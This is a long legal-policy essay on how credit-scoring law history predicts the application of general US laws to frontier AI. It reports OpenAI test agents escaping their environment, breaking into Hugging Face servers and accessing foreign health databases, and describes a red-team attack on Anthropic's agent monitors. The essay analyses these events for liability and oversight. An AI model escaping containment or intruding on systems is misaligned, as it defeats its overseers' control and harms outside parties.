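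The main explanation is the bureaus' incentives. Consumers are not the bureaus' customers and cannot take their business elsewhere. Congress also shielded bureaus from defamation suits if they complied with the Act. A bureau therefore gains by spending as little as possible on honoring consumers' rights, or by selling something alongside those rights.

Hoofnagle gives many examples of problems at the credit bureaus. In 2000 the FTC sued all three national bureaus for failing to answer their phones. More than a million calls to Experian and Trans Union had gone unanswered, as had hundreds of thousands to Equifax, which paid further fines a year later. After Congress required free annual reports, Experian drew people to a similarly named website that sold credit monitoring. Trans Union sold data for marketing lists and argued that the First Amendment protected this. Trans Union also regularly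 merged the files of Judy Thomas and Judith Upton, whose Social Security numbers differed by one digit.

Most of these examples show bureaus neglecting their duties to answer consumers and correct files, and any law on credit files would need such duties. Only the marketing cases are clear breaches of the limits on use. Hoofnagle also counts everyone who disputed an item in the FTC's accuracy study as having a material error, though the bureaus did not make changes for all of them.

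The argument against relying on use limits alone is still persuasive, because the Act's accuracy rule in effect limited collection. The rule requires a bureau to delete a disputed item that it cannot verify. Gossip about drinking or unmarried couples is very hard to verify, so bureaus largely stopped collecting it, which solved the problem that had most alarmed Congress in 1970.

The defamation shield complicates Dickinson's case for general law. Congress replaced an old tort remedy with a statute, and Hoofnagle thinks the bureaus became less careful as a result. But investigators invented derogatory stories about people before 1970, when the threat of defamation suits was supposed to keep them honest.

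### Was some of the delay useful?

Officials did learn from some of the delay. The Board's first answer on refusal letters, a 1977 checklist, came quickly and was faulty. By 1983 it could draw on the Ward case and on the FTC's settlements with other retailers. Public comment in 1996 gave the Board a chance to simplify its rule on scorecards for different age groups before lenders had to comply with the first version. When Congress acted in 2003, Californians had been getting their scores for more than two years, and lending there had continued.

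Officials learned much less from waiting when nobody was collecting evidence. The credit bureaus' regulators did not learn from four decades of dispute handling how often files were wrong. A plaintiff who sued a card issuer over ZIP codes today would find no better records of applicants' race in the company's files than Cherry did in 1980.

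## Which existing laws now reach frontier AI?

Both sides of the debate over AI regulation mostly agree that general laws already apply to AI companies. Nathan Leamer directs Build American AI, the advocacy arm of a political group that wants Congress to override state AI laws. According to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, Leamer thinks fraud and product liability laws are sufficient, and would let companies move fast and have the courts deal with problems. The California Attorney General, who has lobbied against such an override, reminded AI companies in 2025 that they must comply with existing California law.

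Whether those laws are enough depends on whom they bind, what someone has to prove, and whether anyone can use them before harm occurs. Responsibility may fall on the developer that builds a model, the deployer that uses it on or for the public, or the user who gives it a task. With a chatbot such as ChatGPT, one company is both developer and deployer.

| Law | What someone must prove | Usual defendant | Beyond its reach before harm |
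|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 and state consumer laws | A misleading claim that matters to consumers, or a practice likely to cause them substantial harm | Developer or deployer that deals with the public | A risky model that the company has promised nothing about and that threatens no consumer yet |
| Product liability | A defect in a product injured someone | Developer, or deployer selling the finished product | Everything, since the claim needs an injury |
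| Negligence | Careless conduct injured someone | Any of the three | Everything, for the same reason |
| Public nuisance | Unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | Developer | Dangers a judge considers speculative |
| Computer-intrusion law | Someone intentionally entered a computer without authorization | User | Building or releasing a capable model |
| Securities law | A statement misled investors about something important | Developer that raises money | Any danger the company describes accurately |

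### Section 5 and its changing uses

In April 2020 the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau published advice for businesses on using AI. The post cited the FCRA and ECOA as proof that the agency had long dealt with automated decisions, and told companies to validate and revalidate their models, as Regulation B requires of lenders whose scoring systems use age. A 2021 FTC post warned that selling or using a racially biased algorithm could be an unfair practice. In April 2023 the FTC, the CFPB, the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission said jointly that their existing powers covered automated systems. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said the laws on the books contained no exemption for AI.

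None of these documents was a rule, so later officials could drop them without a rulemaking. In 2025 the FTC took down a number of AI posts from Khan's term. The agency still follows the general principle and applies Section 5 to AI companies. The warning about bias no longer holds, because by August 2026 the FTC, the CFPB and the Justice Department's legal office had all abandoned effects claims in lending.

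The FTC's earlier AI initiatives largely concerned deceptive claims about what AI could do, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. In 2024, for example, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. The agency has also pursued a company for how it used AI. In 2023 it barred the drugstore chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, alleging that the chain's system had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves.

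The FTC has been less consistent about developers whose customers do the harm. In 2024 it charged Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake product reviews, with giving its users the means to deceive. The commission set aside the resulting order in December 2025. A future commission could revive the theory, but developers have little reason to fear it today.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed another use of the same statute. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the draft policy statement means a company could violate Section 5 by steering its system's answers toward undisclosed goals, including ideological ones, that differ from what users ask for or reasonably expect. The legal test is the ordinary one for deception, which the law firm Spencer Fane traces to a 1983 policy statement. The new part is the assumption that AI companies have implicitly promised accurate and objective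 answers. A company that adjusted its model to reduce bias could have followed the FTC's 2021 advice and still drawn the agency's suspicion in 2026 if it hadn't told its users.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2026), a digital rights group, objects that the proposal would have the FTC judge which AI answers are accurate enough. It argues that this would violate the First Amendment and that asking companies for disclaimers would make matters worse. The objection is weaker when a company expressly advertises neutral answers and secretly does something else, because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising.

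The FTC has meanwhile opened a more conventional inquiry. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the subpoenas concern possible consumer protection violations and reportedly ask for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Eleven days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic has said the inquiry could impose significant costs and change how it designs its models.

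Section 5 is better suited to acting early than the laws on injury, because the FTC doesn't have to wait for a victim. A misleading safety claim is unlawful as soon as a company makes it, and a practice can be unfair if it is only "likely" to cause substantial harm. But the FTC cannot require a company to get approval before it trains or releases a model. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Usually it gets an order, and the company faces penalties only if it violates that order. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also made it much harder for the FTC to recover money for consumers.

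### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models that worked as agents, carrying out tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions. Some escaped the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

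The suit relies on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a company can break it without intending to. The state's public nuisance law lets officials ask a court to end a condition that endangers the community.

According to the complaint's deception claim, OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. This is a familiar kind of consumer case, but it gives developers an incentive to promise little about safety, because doing so lowers their risk of a deception claim. That is one reason newer AI-specific laws require the largest developers to publish their safety plans.

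In its unfairness claim, California objects to OpenAI's conduct itself, alleging that the company deliberately removes protections from its models when it experiments with them. OpenAI has a reasonable answer to that, because a tester can't measure a model's capabilities if the model refuses the task. The stronger allegation is that OpenAI tested unprotected models in an environment it knew to be flawed and "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has found. The company also points to the technical and independent reports it has published and to its stronger safeguards.

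The remedies California seeks from OpenAI include a ban on the practices, the return of money that people and organizations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total penalty depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Eighty violations would bring a penalty of $200,000. If each of a million Californians who saw a misleading safety claim counted as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, with each misleading communication counted as a separate violation.

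The nuisance claim is less certain. California courts made paint companies pay to clean up lead paint they had promoted for homes while knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products. California's case against OpenAI partly avoids this problem because the state blames the company's own testing, not something it sold. The claim therefore resembles a traditional nuisance claim against a factory whose fumes reach its neighbors. OpenAI can reply that it has since strengthened its safeguards and that a past break-in is not a continuing condition. But the complaint also describes later incidents, including unauthorized access to foreign government databases of health information.

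An attorney general can demand documents before suing, as Massachusetts did with the lender Earnest, but the company can resist. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) has also subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's consumer protection statute, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were jointly demanding answers.

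In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed the chatbot to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

### Is a chatbot a product?

In most states, someone hurt by a defective product can sue the company that sold it without proving that the company was careless. In California, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if its risks outweigh its benefits. When weighing risks and benefits, a jury considers whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. This is similar to the search for a less discriminatory scorecard under the effects test.

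These rules cover only products. Courts developed them for physical goods and have generally refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. In 1991, the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* was not liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on the book to choose wild mushrooms to eat. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass. A chatbot has features of both, since it produces sentences and people use it as a tool.

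The main ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expression in its output. Failing to check a user's age, for example, may be a design defect. A complaint that a particular reply was cruel is closer to the mushroom case.

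That line is hard to maintain because a chatbot's design largely determines what it writes. If a developer trains a model to keep people talking, the resulting message could count as either a defect or expression. Plaintiffs have probably drafted their complaints with this in mind. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) describes a mother's suit that blames her daughter's death on the chatbot's design.

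The company also argued that the First Amendment protected the output, because users have a right to receive it even if the machine has no right to speak. The judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, but a court with more evidence could still decide that it is. Plaintiffs would then still have claims about age checks or missing warnings, but would find it much harder to hold a developer liable for the content of an answer. The FTC's power to police accuracy depends on the same question, so a free-speech victory for AI companies would weaken the federal government's plans as well as the families' suits.

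*Garcia* will not resolve these questions, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. That leaves a trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss, which no other court has to follow.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, raises similar questions about ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, allege that the chatbot's design contributed to his suicide and that OpenAI failed to warn of the danger. In November, OpenAI responded that their son had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Neither point is a complete defense under California law, because a seller must allow for misuse it can foresee, and teenagers often ignore terms of use. But both are relevant to what caused the death, which is likely to be the hardest thing for the parents to prove.

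Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed three more suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a claim by the parents of a woman with epilepsy that ChatGPT in effect practiced medicine without a license by designing a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures. Their theory avoids the argument about products, but licensing laws apply to people, and a court would have to decide who was practicing medicine.

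### Does the developer answer for the deployer?

In the suits against OpenAI, the company both built the model and ran the chatbot. Many frontier models instead reach the public through other firms, which pay for access and build their own services with them. An injured customer of such a service may want to sue the model's developer, as a borrower refused credit might have wanted to sue Fair Isaac.

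Under product liability law, a firm that supplies a sound component is generally not liable for a dangerous finished product unless it substantially took part in integrating the component. A steel mill, for example, is generally not liable for a badly designed ladder made from its steel. In *Garcia*, the judge let claims against Google proceed on the theory that it had helped integrate its models into Character.AI.

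The rule works well for a steel supplier, who cannot know what a customer will make, but less well for a model developer, who decides before release how the model responds to a person in distress. The model may respond that way in every service built on it, so a plaintiff could argue that the component itself is defective. The developer will answer that the deployer wrote the instructions, chose the audience and could have added its own checks. Courts will probably divide responsibility according to who controlled the feature that caused the injury, which requires evidence from both companies. Cases on hiring scores under the FCRA raise a similar problem.

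### What care is reasonable?

Negligence law asks whether the defendant took the care a reasonable person would have taken. The best-known formula comes from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand about a barge that broke loose and sank. A defendant is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it, and *L* the loss if the accident happens. Juries rarely see the formula, but it isolates what the parties usually dispute.

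Suppose securing a round of agent testing costs $2 million, and an escape would cost outsiders $100 million. If the chance of an escape is 1 in 20, the expected loss is $5 million, and a developer that skips the precaution is careless. If the chance is 1 in 200, the expected loss is $500,000, and skipping it is reasonable. The result depends on a probability that only the developer can estimate with any confidence. The 80 losses of control that California cites are useful evidence, but the risk they imply depends on whether they occurred in a thousand tests or ten million, and perhaps few of them were dangerous.

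OpenAI's remark that every major laboratory has the same problem is relevant but not decisive. In a 1932 case, Judge Hand held a tugboat owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no radios to receive weather reports, though few tugs then carried them. He wrote that an entire industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Following common practice therefore helps a developer's defense, but it can't excuse ignoring a cheap and available safeguard.

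Negligence law also limits which losses victims can recover. If an AI agent disrupts a company's servers, the company may suffer no physical damage, only cleanup costs and lost business, and courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses. California's Supreme Court applied that rule in 2019 to businesses that lost customers after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Many cyberattack victims could face the same objection.

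A California statute in force since January 2026 bars the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It does not create a duty or set a standard of care, so a plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

### Computer intrusion

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the obvious law for a break-in by software. It criminalizes intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and lets some victims sue. If someone tells an AI agent to break into a company's computers, that person is the natural defendant, and the agent is only a tool. The act also criminalizes attempts, so prosecutors can act before the intruder succeeds.

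The word "intentionally" makes the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act a poor fit for an agent that breaks in on its own. The closest precedent is the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student who released a self-copying program onto the internet in 1988. It spread much further than he intended and disabled computers across the country. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorized access, but not that he intended the damage. But Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside.

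A developer that knew its agents were breaking in and let them continue would be in a worse position, so it could matter a great deal whether OpenAI "ignored" the warning signs or "missed" them. Proof that OpenAI missed them might establish negligence but not a violation of this Act. The Act also bars civil suits over the negligent design of computer software. If a user gives an agent an ordinary task and the agent breaks into a system to finish it, neither the user nor the developer intended the access, so there may be no one to sue or prosecute under the Act.

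### Securities disclosure

Companies that sell shares must not mislead investors. The main antifraud rule covers both private and public companies. Under it, an investor has to show that the defendant knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that the statement caused a loss. A company that offers shares to the public faces stricter liability, because buyers can also sue over errors in its registration documents without proving intent.

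The Securities and Exchange Commission has used these rules against firms that exaggerated their use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $400,000 between them. The rules would also apply to a frontier developer that assured investors its models were under control when its staff knew otherwise.

A company usually faces less risk of a securities fraud claim if it stays silent. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that an omission breaks the antifraud rule only if it makes another statement misleading. An accurate warning reduces the risk further. A company that tells investors its models might cause a catastrophe has complied with securities law and can go on building them. The law protects people who might overpay for the shares, but neighbors, users and hacked companies have no claim under it unless they are also investors.

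### The fight over state law

States rely on their own consumer laws, and injured people mostly sue under state tort law, so preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, could determine much of existing law's reach over frontier AI. President Trump demanded a single federal standard for AI in November 2025. An executive order in December directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband and other grants from states that kept them, according to Fortune (2026). The White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

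A president can't repeal state laws by order, so the administration needs a court to find a conflict with federal law or Congress to pass a new law. The administration argues in its order that state laws burden interstate commerce (Ropes & Gray, 2026). That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that affected farms in other states.

The FTC made the other legal argument when it announced its July proposal. It said Colorado's AI law appeared to force companies to alter their models' output, and that federal regulation implicitly overrides such a law wherever the two conflict. Courts usually find a conflict only if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs a federal purpose. Here a company could often obey both by telling users it had adjusted the output, since Section 5 forbids only undisclosed steering. The FTC's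 theory therefore seems weakest against a state law that allows disclosure. EFF argues more broadly that the agency cannot preempt laws that Congress has not displaced.

By the time the FTC published its proposal, the Colorado law it mainly targeted had changed. The state had replaced the duty to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" with a statement that existing state discrimination laws apply (Arnold & Porter, 2026). Tech Policy Press reports that some observers had assumed the FTC would drop the idea because its March deadline had passed and the original law was gone.

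Federal pressure on states has worked faster than legal argument. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Tennessee legislators gutted a bill on frontier models after the White House intervened, and that a Missouri bill on AI liability met objections that the state might lose $900 million in broadband money. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported in August that the Justice Department had also backed the AI company xAI in its suit against Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images.

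Congress could settle the matter but hasn't. It rejected a ten-year ban on state AI rules in July 2025. A House draft released in June 2026, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), drew heavy criticism from both parties. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would need a bipartisan deal even with all three branches of government involved. In September, after the Hugging Face incident, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but had no quick route to a law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation.

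The White House's proposals to Congress in March 2026 would preempt state laws on the liability of AI developers and shield them from lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Leamer's case for preemption assumes that injured people can still sue under ordinary law. A broadly written liability provision could end suits like *Raine* along with the AI-specific laws, leaving in place Section 5, which consumers cannot enforce themselves.

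## Which patterns are likely to recur?

If Congress leaves in place the general laws that apply to AI, the history of credit scoring gives some idea of how they will absorb frontier models. The six predictions below concern the United States through the end of 2031, and their percentages are judgments. Several of the patterns have already begun, so predicting them is easier and deserves less credit.

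Others have drawn lessons for AI from the same history. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how lenders test for discrimination, and concluded that visits from bank examiners did far more than lawsuits to make lenders test. *An AI fair policy lending agenda for the federal financial regulators* (Akinwumi, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) urged regulators to tell lenders which tests they expected for AI models. Two of its five contributors run a company that sells such tests.

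Avery describes a much less eventful history, in which Congress and the Federal Reserve Board built the legal structure in the 1970s, the law has changed little since the early 1980s, and the big changes were in data and products. If that is right, the law on AI might also settle within a decade or so. Regulation B's definition of a sound scoring system fits this account, since it is still in force. The account fits poorly with score disclosure, which Congress did not require until 2003 and 2010, and with the effects test, which is still disputed.

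### Coverage comes first, and the model's builder is hardest to reach

Even a general statute has to define whom it binds, and legislators write that definition with the firms they know about in mind. A new kind of firm can therefore argue that the statute doesn't cover it before anyone examines its conduct. The company that builds a model often has the strongest argument, because another business uses the model to deal with the public. Fair Isaac designed the formula that most American lenders came to use, yet it is neither a credit bureau under the FCRA nor a creditor under ECOA.

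Legal coverage also affects whether anyone at a firm does compliance work. Everyone Black and colleagues interviewed at lenders covered by the fair lending laws described a unit responsible for compliance. Firms outside those laws don't always have one. An interviewee who knew the insurance business saw no regular bias testing there and expected none until the law required it.

The AI cases have started the same way. Eightfold and Workday both first argued that the hiring statutes did not cover them, before any court had considered whether their software treated applicants fairly. The FTC also dropped its order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, so the order no longer binds that builder.

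There is also good evidence against this. California sued OpenAI and could easily identify the responsible firm, because OpenAI had both built the agents and run the test they escaped from. The new state laws on frontier AI also name the developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers firms that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Naming the developer settles whether the law covers that kind of firm, but it moves the dispute to the thresholds. A developer that reached the same capability with less computing could stay outside the law.

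There is about an 85 percent chance that early rulings will mostly concern what the statutes cover. The second part of the prediction has only a 60 percent chance of being right, and it applies only to developers that supply a model to other businesses. It would be wrong if, by the end of 2031, courts applying general statutes had held developers responsible more often than deployers for decisions the deployers made about people.

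### Explanations shrink to standard forms

A firm that has to explain thousands of decisions needs wording its staff can reuse, and regulators find it easier to publish a sample than to judge each explanation. Once using the sample protects a firm, writing more only adds to its risk. The Board's 1977 checklist of reasons for refusing credit began this way, and its 1983 interpretation then excused lenders from saying how or why a factor counted.

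The Federalist Society's *Opening the Black Box of Lending Compliance* treats this latitude as a strength. The official commentary doesn't require a fixed number of reasons or a single method for choosing them, so lenders could adopt new models without waiting for new rules. Avery also thinks that the reasons still help consumers dispute a refusal. Both points are fair. The stated reason "Type of bank accounts" was enough for a J.C. Penney applicant to work out what had gone wrong, and a standard form makes it easier to compare firms.

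For frontier AI, the main explanations so far are public documents. Developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release and what they will do if it is. If a large developer materially changes its framework, California requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

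*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much a reader can learn from such explanations. Zhu compared successive versions of twelve developers' public frameworks, one commitment at a time. A change counted as material if, for example, it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it bound the company. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Eight of the revisions came with an account, and five of them are listed here with the total for all eight.

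| Revision | Material changes | Reader could identify the change | Account mentioned only the general type | Account omitted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Microsoft, first to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 |

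A reader could therefore identify 36 percent of the changes. The middle column most closely matches a credit refusal letter, since it covers cases where the company named a subject without saying how it had changed. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds once referred to AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The company later replaced "2020–2024 rates" with "historical rates" and dropped the "2x". In its announcement, it said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

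California's law does not seem to have helped yet. In the five revisions published after it took effect, 67 percent of material changes were missing or only partly described, compared with 60 percent in the three earlier ones. Eight revisions are too few to say that the law made no difference. Language models did much of the coding under Zhu's direction, and no second person coded independently. The models disagreed mainly over whether a change was fully or only partly described, so the split between those two columns is the least reliable part of the table.

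Rules about training data may produce even less. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, and the EU gives providers a template for a similar summary. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that enforcement of both is weak and that a developer may rationally choose not to comply, because an honest summary could expose it to a more expensive copyright or privacy claim. The paper does not count how many developers have made this choice. Lenders faced a milder version of the same incentive, since a precise refusal letter could give an applicant grounds to sue.

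Anthropic is the best counterexample. It published a redline, a marked-up comparison that shows every change, for five of the seven revisions of its main policy, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Zhu proposes a duty to list each material change and its direction, which would be easy to meet and to check.

Standard forms look about 75 percent likely to prevail over developers' own accounts. The prediction would fail if a repeat of Zhu's count on the 2030 and 2031 revisions found that a reader could identify three-quarters of the material changes from those accounts.

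### "Sound" comes to mean that the company followed a procedure

Regulators who cannot check a result tend to check the steps meant to produce it. The company usually does the testing, because it has the data and the expertise. Regulation B's conditions for a sound scoring system follow this pattern, and lenders apply them to their own systems.

Interviews by Black and colleagues show how lenders apply such a standard. Nearly all believed they had to test their models for discrimination and had written procedures for it, but their methods varied widely. Some built thousands of candidate models and picked the fairest among those that predicted almost as well as the best one. Most removed one input at a time and retrained the model. The Federal Reserve economists' 2010 results suggest that this second method was unlikely to find much.

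Company executives usually made the final decision on which alternatives were acceptable. One interviewee described modelers who would reject an alternative that scored 49 on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov scale because the original scored 50. The same interviewee complained that lenders let models lose several percent of their accuracy through drift before retraining them. Another said that many institutions wanted a "credible performance" of the search to show the regulator. Staff wrote memos to justify the remaining gaps, and these memos were often the main product.

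Frontier AI laws rely on the same method. California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but lets them choose the thresholds and tests. Elicitation's *(Un)supervised*, a newsletter essay by a co-author of the lending study, argues that such laws are better than relying on goodwill. It also warns, based on the lending experience, that the process can become "compliance theater" when firms are free to define their own tests.

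A company that writes its own standard can also loosen it. Of the 306 changes that Zhu traced to an earlier commitment, 230 weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. For 70 percent of the weakened commitments, readers could not fully identify the change from the companies' accounts, compared with 52 percent of the strengthened ones. The companies also added 173 new commitments, so the frameworks grew even as they loosened. Some of the loosening may reflect what companies learned from experience, and Zhu draws no conclusion about motive.

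Some AI developers have begun to use safety cases, a method from nuclear power, railways and offshore oil. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case is more demanding than a checklist because the company has to make a claim that could be shown to be wrong. But the company writes the argument, and its own managers often judge it. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people aboard. An independent review found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise and had missed the danger.

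Outside evaluation would be a better check, but so far it has been narrow. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators have mostly tested models before release through an external interface. Such a test can show how a model responds to a prompt, but not whether the developer's staff would notice if an agent inside the company misbehaved. Companies also decide for themselves when to use outside evaluators. Anthropic's policy provides for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's does so "when available and feasible".

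The strongest evidence against the prediction comes from evaluators who worked inside the companies. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This exercise checked results rather than paperwork. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not question the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees.

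Illinois has gone further than the other states. *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026), written after the legislature passed the state's frontier AI law, SB 315, reported that it requires annual independent third-party audits. But the developer hires the auditor, and according to the text that Charnock and colleagues quote, the auditor checks compliance with that section of the law. An auditor could apparently confirm that a developer had published a framework and followed it without judging whether the framework was any good.

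In all these arrangements the developer chooses its checker. A bank cannot choose its examiners or turn them away, and nuclear and meat companies must also accept inspectors by law. Without a similar requirement for AI developers, there is an 80 percent chance that "sound" will mean that the developer followed its procedure. The chance that most checking stays in-house through 2031 is lower, perhaps 60 percent, because outsiders' access has grown quickly in a single year. It would be good evidence against these predictions if a developer were penalized under a frontier AI statute for releasing a dangerous model even though it had followed its own framework exactly, or if a public agency regularly sent in evaluators of its own choosing.

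### Agencies do most of the interpreting, and later officials reverse them

Agencies will likely interpret general statutes through guidance that their later leaders withdraw. This is the safest of the six predictions, at about 90 percent, because it has already happened once. General words need interpretation, courts hear few cases, and an agency can publish its view in a few pages. The agency's next leaders can withdraw that guidance just as easily. The CFPB issued three circulars on AI and scoring between 2022 and 2024 and had withdrawn all of them by May 2025. The FTC also reversed course on AI bias between 2021 and 2026, though Section 5 did not change in that time.

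An agency's view can shape an industry even when it has no legal force. Black and colleagues found that many lenders estimated applicants' race from surnames and addresses because a CFPB white paper had indicated that the method was usable, though no rule required it. Lenders kept to methods that regulators had accepted, even when their own staff thought better ones existed. Some interviewees wanted the CFPB to state how much accuracy a lender must give up. It never did, and in 2025 it stopped pursuing cases based purely on statistics.

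Courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, so a new administration will find it much harder to reverse an interpretation once judges have ruled on it. Under the old doctrine, a 2005 decision let an agency replace a court's earlier reading with its own. Now a court's reading stands until a higher court or Congress changes it.

Until a court rules, the change probably makes reversal faster. An agency can no longer secure its view through a full rulemaking, so it has more reason to issue guidance instead, which is quicker to write and withdraw. Guidance rarely received the strong form of deference anyway, and a decision not to enforce a law hardly ever reaches a judge. New officials can also say that they are only correcting their predecessors' mistake, as the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel did when it abandoned its 2018 view of ECOA. Agencies still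 have a reason to avoid reversals, because judges give more weight to a view that an agency has held consistently, and each reversal makes its next reading less persuasive.

Courts have ruled on very few questions about frontier AI. As a result, most of the period to 2031 will fall into the faster phase, and the loss of deference will probably speed up reversals overall.

State laws weaken the prediction that AI policy will change with the party in power, because California, New York and Illinois have written developers' duties into statutes. An attorney general who dislikes these laws can decline to enforce them but cannot repeal them. The prediction will have failed if the president who takes office in January 2029 is from the other party and federal guidance on AI is largely the same two years later.

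### Congress trades new duties for preemption

Before 2026, bills to block state AI laws offered their opponents little. After the ten-year ban failed in July 2025, Republican lawmakers proposed language that November to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress did not pass that either.

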